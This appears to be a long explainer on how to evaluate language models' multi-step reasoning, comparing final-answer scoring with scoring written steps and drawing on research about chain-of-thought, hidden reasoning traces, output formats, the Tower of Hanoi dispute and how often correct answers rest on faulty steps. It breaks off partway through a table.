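# Scoring written reasoning or only final answers: how to evaluate language models on multi-step analysis

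## Final answers, written steps and what a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the responses. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some benchmarks ask for a fact or a label. Others set problems that take several steps, such as an arithmetic word problem or an estimate of a company's costs, and the designer has to decide which parts of the response to mark. Final-answer scoring checks only whether the last result stated in the response matches the answer key. Step scoring marks the intermediate steps stated in the response, and may also mark the final answer.

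Scoring final answers is much more common than scoring written reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and broke each one into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the answer agrees with the key. Exact matching appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 17.1% used a language model as a judge for any part of the scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings. The review covered conference papers only up to 2024, so newer benchmarks may differ.

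To score final answers, an evaluator tells the model where to put its answer and uses a program to compare it with the key. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, for example, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) told models to solve each math problem step by step and to finish with "The answer is X." Format is the weak point, because a carelessly written program will reject "240 dollars" when the key is "240". Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required a specific output format, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce.

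Scoring steps is more complicated than scoring final answers. First, the model has to write its steps down, and the instructions and settings used to get it to do so are called elicitation. Then a person or a program has to divide the text into steps and judge them. The judge can look for milestones, which are intermediate results in a reference solution, or check whether each step is correct.

A benchmark can ask a model for written steps and still score only its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) took their headline results from final answers in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put worked examples into the prompt so that the model would write a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before giving the answer. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example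 in the prompt gave only an answer, but when the example included worked steps, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and answered 9. Wei and colleagues preferred the term "chain of thought" to "solution" because the text imitates thinking on the way to an answer, while solutions and explanations usually come after the answer.

For a one-step question such as 30 × 24, it hardly matters whether the written reasoning or only the final answer is scored, because a wrong answer is also a wrong step. On longer problems the two scores can differ, because the final answer depends on many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. It will complete a five-step problem without an error about 77% of the time, and a twenty-step problem about 36% of the time. The final-answer score falls by more than half, although the model is equally reliable at each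 step. Errors can also cancel out and leave a correct final answer, in which case the final-answer score does not reflect them.

### One problem, four responses

A shop buys 40 items at $15 each. It sells 30 of them at $24 and the other 10 at $12. What is its profit?

The answer is $240. A reference solution has six milestones: the quantities 30 and 10, the takings of 720 and 120 from the two batches, the total takings of 840 and the purchase cost of 600. Here are four responses a model might give, with the marks each would earn.

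| Response | What it states | Final answer | Milestones found | Valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 30 × 24 = 720; 10 × 12 = 120; 720 + 120 = 840; 40 × 15 = 600; 840 − 600 = 240 | Right | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Cancelling slips | 30 × 24 = 710; 10 × 12 = 130; 710 + 130 = 840; 40 × 15 = 600; 840 − 600 = 240 | Right | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Last slip | 30 × 24 = 720; 10 × 12 = 120; 720 + 120 = 840; 40 × 15 = 600; 840 − 600 = 340 | Wrong | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
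| Bare answer | 240 | Right | 0 of 6 | None to mark |

Final-answer scoring gives the same score to the sound solution, the response with cancelling slips and the bare answer, and gives zero to the response with a slip in the last step. Milestone scoring gives that response the same score as the sound solution, because the faulty subtraction comes after the final milestone. A benchmark that used milestones alone would give full marks to a response that overstates the profit by $100, which is a good reason to check the answer as well.

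*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to turn the column of valid steps into a score. The step validity rate is the share of valid steps in each response, averaged over all responses. The verified solution rate is the share of responses in which every step is valid. If a response has T steps, and vᵢ is 1 when step i is valid and 0 when it is not, the first measure averages (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) / T over all responses and the second averages the product v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T.

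For the three shop responses that contain steps, the step validity rate is (1 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.8. The verified solution rate is one in three. So an evaluator could use the same three responses to report that a model's steps are 80% valid or that two thirds of its solutions contain an error.

The bare answer, "240", has no steps, so the first measure divides by zero. The second takes the product of an empty list, which is 1 by convention, so a program that followed the formula literally would record the answer as a fully verified solution. The benchmark therefore needs an explicit rule for responses without steps. If it scores such responses as zero on both measures, the step validity rate over all four responses is 0.6 and the verified solution rate is 0.25, compared with a final-answer accuracy of 0.75.

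### Which text the grader reads

A model that replies with only "240" may have written a page of arithmetic first. A reasoning model is a model trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not anyone asks for one. This text, called the reasoning trace, is separate from the reply, which may include as much or as little of it as the model puts there. The written solution is the steps and answer presented in the reply.

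Researchers can run open models themselves, so they can compare a model's reasoning trace with its written solution. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues did this for seven open models on three sets of math problems. They had another model split each text into steps and label every step with a level of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that sorts thinking into six kinds. The labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Evaluating, which means checking and critiquing, made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces and 5.4% of those in the written solutions. Recalling and carrying out procedures together made up nearly three quarters of the steps in the solutions. One trace they print compares a mechanic's revenue on two days. It reaches the right difference of $40, then continues with "Wait, that seems straightforward" and works through both days again, a second pass that a tidy solution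 would leave out.

The score can depend on whether the grader marks the trace or the written solution. Suppose the trace for the shop problem runs "30 × 24 = 710, no, 720" and goes on correctly to 240, while the written solution gives 720 for that step and leaves out the 710. A grader who marks every line of the trace finds an invalid step, so the verified solution rate for that response is 0. A grader who marks the written solution finds no errors and records 1. The designer can decide whether a model should lose marks for a slip it caught, but has to know which text the score came from.

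Graders usually cannot read a commercial model's reasoning trace. OpenAI's developer page *Reasoning models* says that the company does not expose the raw reasoning, though it bills customers for it. A tester can see how long the trace was. In one sample record, reasoning used 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The tester can also request a summary, which arrives separately from the reply. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement, with summaries on request and billing for the full thoughts.

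A provider's summary of the reasoning is a separate text and may have a different author. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model from the one under test writes the summary, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and many recent models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it. On easy arithmetic, a summary can look just like a solution. In Anthropic's example, which asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the summary lists three divisions and the result, 21, and the reply sets out the same method. A grader could mark either text. But if the summary of a shop trace contained 710, nobody outside the company could tell whether the solver or the summariser had made the mistake. A summary that leaves out a wrong turn also makes the trace look cleaner than it was.

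The written solution is therefore the only text that a benchmark comparing models from several companies can collect from all of them on equal terms. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns developers that asking the model to reproduce or explain its internal reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal. The prompt for the shop problem should make clear that the worked solution is meant to justify the answer, not to reproduce or explain that internal reasoning.

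### Validity, faithfulness and construct validity

A step is valid if it is correct and follows from what came before. In the response with cancelling slips, 30 × 24 = 710 is invalid because the product is 720. Two lines later, 710 + 130 = 840 is valid because the sum is right and follows from the two figures above it. Some graders might prefer to mark down every step that rests on an earlier error, which would lower the response's score. Nwadike and colleagues ask for both local correctness and consistency across the whole trace, and they prefer a mechanical check, such as redoing the arithmetic, to a judgment of whether the text sounds plausible.

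Written steps are faithful if they reflect what the model relied on to reach its answer, whether or not they are valid. A model might recall 240 from a copy of the problem in its training data and then write five correct lines around it, which would be valid but unfaithful. The last slip would be faithful but invalid if the model did subtract 600 from 840 and get 340. The cancelling slips, two errors of exactly ten in opposite directions, are suspicious. They may be a coincidence, or the model may have got the total from somewhere else and written figures to fit. Reading the response can't show which happened. Finding out requires changing a step, for instance replacing 720 with 750 in a sound solution and checking whether the model, continuing from there, arrives at 270.

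Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures the ability that the test's makers say it measures. It is a property of the whole test and is unrelated to the validity of any single step. If the makers claim only that a model gets shop profits right, final-answer scoring fits the claim well, and the last slip deserves its zero, because the right plan is of little use to a shopkeeper with the wrong profit. If they claim that the model can analyse a problem in several steps, the same score is harder to defend, because it gives the cancelling slips as much credit as the sound solution and doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer or recalled it. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has seen three problems of a kind may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may complete the next by following a familiar pattern.

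Scoring the steps does not guarantee construct validity either. A model that has memorised the answer to the shop problem may have memorised the working too. The zero for the bare answer may reflect how the model read the instructions and have little to do with its arithmetic. Bean and colleagues advise designers to test secondary demands such as following instructions separately, so that formatting errors are not counted as reasoning errors. In their review, 53.4% of the benchmarks came with some evidence of construct validity.

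Part of that evidence can be statistical. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses two criteria that go back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). For example, shop problems should rank models much as payroll problems do, and less like a geography quiz does. If the shop ranking matches the geography ranking just as closely, the shop score probably reflects how good a model is at benchmarks in general. The criteria apply to step scores as much as to final-answer scores.

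### Why a test might want the steps, and why it might not

The steps show where a response went wrong. An answer of 340 could come from a bad plan, a misread price or a faulty subtraction, and only the working identifies the subtraction. A grader who sees the working can give partial credit for the four sound lines and withhold full credit from an answer that was right by luck. Wei and colleagues found two such answers among the 50 correct ones they read. But step scoring costs more, and graders make mistakes. The shop problem needs one comparison if only the final answer is scored, but five judgments if the steps are scored, usually by a paid person or model. If the grader misjudges one step in fifty, about one in ten five-step solutions will contain a wrong mark. Asking for steps can also change the performance being measured, as in the cafeteria apples problem, where only the model that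 wrote out its working got the sum right.

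## How asking for steps changes what a model does

To score steps, an evaluator first has to get the model to write them, and the request itself can raise or lower the final-answer score. The table shows how the five common ways of asking might look for the shop problem from the previous section.

| Method | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The problem and the words "Think step by step" | Working in any layout, then the answer |
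| Worked examples | Other problems with full solutions, then the shop problem | Working that imitates the examples |
| Fixed template | The problem and a form with fields such as "revenue", "cost" and "profit" | A completed form, often in JSON, a data format that programs can read |
| Separate sub-questions | "How much did the first 30 items bring in?", then further questions one at a time | A short answer to each question |
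| Reasoning setting | The problem alone, with the model's reasoning effort set to high, for example | A reasoning trace, which the provider may hide, and a reply |

An instruction to reason step by step is the easiest way to ask for steps, but models don't always follow it. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) added "Let's think step by step" to questions that asked GPT-4 for a numerical score. GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasoning, and sometimes gave it after the score, too late to affect it. A stricter prompt made GPT-4 give its reasons first, but the results were still worse than with no request for steps. Reasoning models may also keep reasoning when told to answer directly, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). An evaluator who compares scores with and without steps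 should therefore read some of the responses to check that the two sets really differ.

Worked examples give more control over the layout, but the evaluator's program then has to find the answer in that layout. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one solved problem from GSM8K and then tested it on others. The model scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer after the row of hash signs that the dataset uses, and 86.9% when they asked the model to restate its final number alone. The prompt for the solutions was the same both times, so most of the answers the program marked wrong were correct but not where it looked for them.

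A template or a set of sub-questions gives away part of the solution. A form with fields for revenue, cost and profit shows the model which calculation to do, so filling it in correctly demonstrates arithmetic but not planning. A template can also fix the number of steps at, say, three or five, which Nwadike and colleagues warn against because the number a problem needs may depend on what the solver finds along the way. With sub-questions, the designer also has to decide how to handle mistakes. If the model answers that the first batch brought in $710 when the correct figure is $720, the designer can use $710 in the next question and let the error spread, or supply $720 and test the remaining steps separately.

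A reasoning setting changes how much a model writes before it replies, without changing the prompt. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models accept effort levels from none to max, and Google's Gemini has a thinking level. It also reports that raising the effort from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent open model, lifted the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. A benchmark score for that model therefore means little without the setting. More reasoning also needs a higher length limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) traced one implausibly low score for a Qwen model, 0.272, to reasoning that had hit the limit.

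### Why written steps can add computation

A language model produces one token at a time, and it chooses each token by running its input through a stack of layers, called a forward pass. The number of layers is the same for 2 + 2 as for a company's accounts. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of operations that each depend on the one before. Nwadike and colleagues cite theoretical work on this limit, which covers transformers (the standard design for language models) and some of their rivals. A single pass can't be expected to solve, in general, problems whose chain of dependent operations grows with the length of the input.

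Suppose a bank account starts at $100, fifty payments go in and out, and the bank charges a fee whenever the balance falls below zero. Whether the tenth payment triggers a fee depends on the balance after the ninth, which depends on the balance after the eighth, and so on. A model that has to give the closing balance immediately must do all of these calculations in one pass through its layers. If it writes down the balance after each payment, the next pass can read that figure and make just one update. The model can get a result from its top layer back to its bottom layer only by writing it as a token and reading it again.

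Nwadike and colleagues cite an idealised analysis in which a transformer that may write t(n) tokens for an input of length n can carry out any t(n)-step computation of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The analysis assumes the transformer has the right parameters, and does not guarantee that a trained model will use its tokens well.

In an early test of the idea, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots gave the models extra passes but no place to record intermediate results, and accuracy stayed close to what it was without steps. It also didn't help when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation helped on problems with one or two steps, but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is a large part of the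 work.

Writing out steps lets a model record intermediate results and use them later, which it can't do if it must answer at once. A benchmark that asks for steps therefore measures what the model can do with that written work. The request adds less for a reasoning model, because it already writes at length before it replies.

### Where steps help and where they hurt

In the first results, from 2022, Wei and colleagues more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. On problems that needed a single step, the largest models gained very little or lost accuracy.

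In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined how far those gains extend beyond mathematics. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. Even that small difference may overstate the benefit of a chain of thought, since it uses more computation than a direct answer.

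Sprague and colleagues' own experiments, with 14 models and 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. Asking for steps raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K but by almost nothing on commonsense and reading questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. The researchers then separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that written steps helped mainly with the latter. Models did better still when they wrote a formal plan and passed it to a solver program. These results suggest that, on a benchmark of business analysis, asking for steps will raise scores on the calculations much more than on the judgments about which calculations matter.

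Asking for steps lowers accuracy on some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In one, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and judges whether a new string follows them too. Guessing would be right half the time. On 4,400 such questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. The largest drop they report, 36.3 points, is weaker evidence because it compares OpenAI's o1-preview with a different model, GPT-4o.

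Writing steps also hurt all six vision models that Liu and colleagues tested on face recognition, and it slowed every model they tested on learning labels that follow a general rule with exceptions. The other three tasks gave mixed results. In one of them, spotting a logical inconsistency, models generally did better with steps, probably because they have more knowledge of formal logic than the people in the original experiments had. None of the six tasks resembles a profit calculation, so the results matter more for a benchmark that mixes calculation with pattern recognition, where asking for steps could raise one part of the score and lower another.

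By 2025 many models wrote steps without being asked. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 25 times under each of three prompts. They told the models to "think step by step", told them to answer directly without explanation, or gave neither instruction. Among the models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps raised average scores over direct answers by up to 13.5%, the figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of that gain comes from the baseline, because telling many models to answer directly stops them from writing the steps they would normally write.

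The averages also don't show that Gemini 1.5 Pro became less consistent when it wrote steps. It answered fewer questions correctly in all 25 trials, a drop of 17.2%. Reasoning models had little left to gain from being asked for steps: o3-mini improved by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse by 3.3%. The request also made these models take 20 to 80% longer, typically another 10 to 20 seconds per question.

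Worked examples have lost even more of their usefulness. Pushkin and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, first with the problem alone and then with solved examples from the dataset.

| Model | Bare problem | Best result with dataset examples | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8% | 74.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
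| Llama 3.1 | 67.3% | 80.3% | 81.4% |

The examples helped only Llama, the model least specialised in mathematics. When each model was given its own earlier solutions as examples, Mathstral returned to about 83% and Qwen to about 89%. The dataset's terse style seems to have been the problem, since the models did much better with solutions in their own style. A benchmark that still uses the 2022 method may understate what a newer model can do.

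The effect of asking for steps also depends on a model's training and output limit. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 164 programming problems. "Think step by step" raised the score of the base version, which had learned only to continue text, from 9.8% to 23.2%, but lowered the score of the version trained to follow instructions from 64.6% to 49.4%. The second version wrote longer responses, so more of them reached the 512-token limit, and every response that reached it failed. Accuracy also fell from 66.7% to 52.3% among the responses that finished, so a higher limit would have fixed only part of the loss. The harm disappeared in versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

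More built-in reasoning doesn't always help either. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, found that extended thinking improved answers about what people mean in social situations. It lowered scores on some questions about physics and some about the scope of a word, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first guess after reasoning further. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones. That alone doesn't show that length causes mistakes, because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers.

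Experiments that vary the length of the reasoning give better evidence. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied questions about what other people know or believe, and found that limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced errors. It also found that models worked backwards from the listed options to a justification. Having them reason before looking at the options made them less likely to choose wrong ones. A benchmark that scores the steps should probably use the same order or leave the options out.

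### What a rigid format costs

Graders like templates because a program can find each step in a known place, but having to fit its working into a template can make a model less accurate. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models with four output formats on competition mathematics, graduate science, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. In most cases, open-weight models (which anyone can download) were less accurate in a structured format than in free text, while recent closed models lost almost no accuracy.

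Accuracy falls most when the required format leaves no room for working. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on hard mathematics problems. Requiring valid JSON but no particular fields lowered accuracy by 9 points, which could be due to chance. When the model had to reply with a function call, a structured message that triggers a program, accuracy fell to 10%. The model filled in the fields without reasoning first, and its typical response shrank from 752 tokens to 328. This is what we would expect from the fixed-depth argument when a model can't write out intermediate steps.

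A designer can request a format in the prompt or enforce it with a program that blocks any token that would break it. Researchers disagree about which of these lowers accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points in three models, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. *The Format Tax* found that accuracy fell with or without enforcement. The first result comes from only three models, and the two experiments used different tasks, so neither gives a correction that evaluators could apply to another model. It is safer to run a sample of the benchmark in free text and compare the scores.

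*The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out another risk for small models when they have to write their partial results in a format designed for software, with field names, quotation marks and brackets. The output can be correctly formatted but contain the wrong number, and a checker that looks only at the format will accept it.

*The Format Tax* also found that a model recovers most of the lost accuracy if it reasons freely first and then copies its work into the template in a second pass. For the shop problem, that means asking for an ordinary worked solution and then for a form with revenue, cost and profit. The second pass can introduce copying errors, so the grader should keep the free text. If there is only one pass, the fields for working should come before the field for the answer, so that the model works out the revenue before it gives a profit.

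### Why a judge has to cut up the trace

Templates work on a model's reply but don't work well on its reasoning trace, because the model keeps to the pattern it learned for traces during training. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this when building *MM-THEBench*, a benchmark of 1,340 questions about images and videos. They could not reliably prompt reasoning models to lay out their traces step by step, so they used a separate judge model, Qwen3-32B, to cut each trace into steps afterwards. If a trace was too long for the judge to read at once, a program first split it at words such as "Wait". The judge then compared the pieces with a reference list of about four necessary steps per question.

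Huang and colleagues scored traces from ten models, including several open ones. They had no traces for GPT-5, o3 and two Gemini models, so they asked these models for step-by-step reasoning in the reply and scored that instead. On the image questions, between 17% and 26% of the steps in the traces matched a necessary step, compared with 33% to 40% in the replies. A written solution tends to be tidier than a trace even when the same model writes both, so we can't conclude from these figures that the second group reasons more efficiently. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first draft of the reference steps, which may have helped its score.

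The group with traces included two Claude models, and Anthropic now offers at most summaries of their traces. Someone repeating the experiment today could collect full traces from open models, but would have to use summaries or written solutions for the leading commercial ones.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

An argument in 2025 about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle showed how much can depend on the form in which a test asks for steps. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. This takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 moves, and since M(1) = 1, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer,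 while the method stays the same.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They asked for the complete list of moves and used a simulator to check each move. They took 25 samples at each level of difficulty and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. Claude solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at around eight discs, and accuracy dropped to near zero with more discs. Close to that point, the models also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed generalisable problem-solving skills.

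Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, replied that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out every move. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. The table applies that estimate and also shows the chance of a perfect list for a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, assuming independent errors.

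| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |

With 15 discs, the list of moves cannot fit into 64,000 tokens, so a failure there is not evidence about a model's reasoning. But an eight-disc list uses only a small part of that limit. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. One model did write that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long.

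A constant error rate does not fully explain the results either. A model that solves 95% of five-disc puzzles, with the same error rate on every move, should still solve about 18% of ten-disc puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that models solved almost none. They also found that Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but made its first error before move 50 with 12. Something about the longer puzzles made the early moves less reliable, or made the model stop listing them properly.

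Lawsen then asked for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 discs, instead of a list of moves. Several models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. This request tests whether a model knows the method and can express it as code, and leaves the moves to a computer. The same few lines work for 3 discs or 15, so adding discs no longer makes the task harder. A model may also just remember the program, since it appears in many textbooks.

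The two results are compatible. Shojaee and colleagues had also put the solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same point. The models had the method but could not carry it out by hand over hundreds of moves. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on what the test is for. An analyst who can write a correct spreadsheet formula doesn't need to fill in a thousand rows by hand, but a model that has to keep track of a long process without such a tool does need to carry out each step accurately.

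Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking for a few moves at a time. Each prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro started from the position the previous reply had reached, so no reply had to be long. They ran 10 trials at each size from 3 to 10 discs. The model still had trouble at around eight discs, which counts against the idea that long replies were the whole problem. But it still had to get every move right, so the test does not rule out accumulated errors. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns. With four or more discs, they often went back and forth, making only legal moves but not solving the puzzle.

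Another of the four puzzles, River Crossing, had a plain design error. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so the length of a solution was a poor guide to its difficulty.

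These experiments used models from 2025, so the point of collapse is out of date, but scoring a long list of moves is still a problem. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a seven-disc attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that is correct up to move 22 and breaks a rule at move 23. The model continues, and at move 63 its output states that all the discs have reached the last peg, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. A grader who reads only the closing statement would accept the attempt, and one who marks the whole list right or wrong would give it the same zero as a response that never started. Recording the first illegal move, and whether the model stopped early or broke a rule, would separate these cases with almost no extra work, because the simulator already checks every move.

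## How often correct answers rest on faulty steps

How much final-answer scoring overstates a model's ability to write sound solutions depends on how many of its correct answers rest on faulty steps. Let A be the share of problems that a model answers correctly, and f the share of those correct answers whose written steps contain a fault. The share of problems with both a correct answer and a sound solution is then

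S = A(1 − f)

If a model answers 80% of problems correctly (A) and a quarter of those correct answers rest on faulty steps (f), the share of problems with both a correct answer and sound steps (S) is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Researchers often report the drop from A to S in percentage points, which can obscure how common faults are among correct answers. A drop of 20 points means that f is 22% for a model that answers 90% of problems correctly, but 67% for a model that answers 30% correctly.

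Guessing is one way to get a correct answer without a sound solution. Suppose a model can properly solve a share s of the problems and guesses on the rest, and each guess has a probability g of being right. Its answer accuracy is

A = s + (1 − s)g

With s = 0.4 and six options, g is 1/6 and A = 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. A fifth of the correct answers are guesses. The table shows how that fraction changes with problem difficulty, both for six options and for answers where a guess is right once in 100 tries.

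| Problems the model can solve | A with six options | Guesses among correct answers | A with g = 1/100 | Guesses among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 2% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 41% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 60% | 11% | 8% |

Harder problems raise f even when the answers are no easier to guess, because the model finds fewer real solutions and guesses more often. The formula leaves out errors that cancel out, like those in the shop problem. It also doesn't determine g. A model that tries a few numbers and notices a pattern can guess correctly much more often than the number of options suggests.

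### From grade-school problems to olympiads

On easy problems with numerical answers, solutions that reach the correct answer rarely contain faulty reasoning. Among 50 correct answers on GSM8K, Wei and colleagues found two that were lucky, and in their appendix they count only one with incorrect reasoning. A sample of 50 is too small to estimate the share precisely, since one fault in 50 is compatible with a true share of up to about 10%.

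*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger sample of solutions to four sets of mathematics problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and people with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first faulty step in each.

| Problem set | Correct answers checked | With a faulty step | Share (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
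| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The greater length of solutions to harder problems explains little of the increase. If faults are independent, an f of 3.5% on GSM8K, where solutions have about five steps, means that roughly 0.7% of steps are faulty. On Omni-MATH, where solutions have about eight steps, the same calculation gives 9%. The pattern also held for each model separately, so it doesn't come from weaker models writing more of the hard solutions.

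The true shares may be even higher. Zheng and colleagues had three to five experts read each solution and discarded the roughly 30% on which no three agreed. The discarded solutions probably included more than their share of faulty ones, because readers of a faulty solution had to agree on which step went wrong first, and they took longer to reach agreement than readers of a sound one. However, the experts also counted a missing justification as a fault, so a solution could fail without containing a false statement.

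*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports much higher figures for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Between 50% and 69% of each model's correct answers had flawed reasoning, averaged over GSM8K, a set of science questions and a set of questions that combine facts from several articles. Three model judges scored every step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and Advani flagged a solution if its average was below 0.8. One wrong step is therefore enough to flag a four-step solution, which averages 0.75, but not a five-step solution, which averages exactly 0.8.

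The model judges flagged between 44% and 63% of the correct GSM8K answers, while human experts in ProcessBench found faults in 3.5%. The judges' figure should have been lower, because their threshold let some faulty solutions through, whereas the experts looked for any fault. Some of the ProcessBench models were larger, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The judges more likely marked sound steps as flawed. Advani showed that they largely agreed with each other on 500 steps, but they would also agree if they made the same mistakes. The human count is therefore the better estimate for GSM8K.

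### Problems with guessable answers

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found the largest drops with IneqMath, a benchmark they built for *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. A traditional olympiad problem might ask for a proof that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b. IneqMath turns such a problem into a question with a short answer, such as finding the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds. A program can check the answer, which is 2. But a model can also reach 2 by setting a and b to 1, which gives 2 ≥ C, and guessing that no other values set a tighter limit.

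Medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, wrote the 200 test problems. In 96 of them, the model has to find a constant like C. In the other 104, it has to choose which of six options describes the relation between two expressions: ≤, ≥, =, <, > or none of these. The model is prompted to give rigorous steps, and a response counts as fully correct only if it passes all five model judges. The last column of the table gives the average share of responses that failed each judge.

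| Judge | What it checks | Model used | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the answer is equivalent to the key, even in another form | GPT-4o mini | 57.0% |
| Toy case | Whether the solution draws a general conclusion from a few examples | o4-mini | 59.7% |
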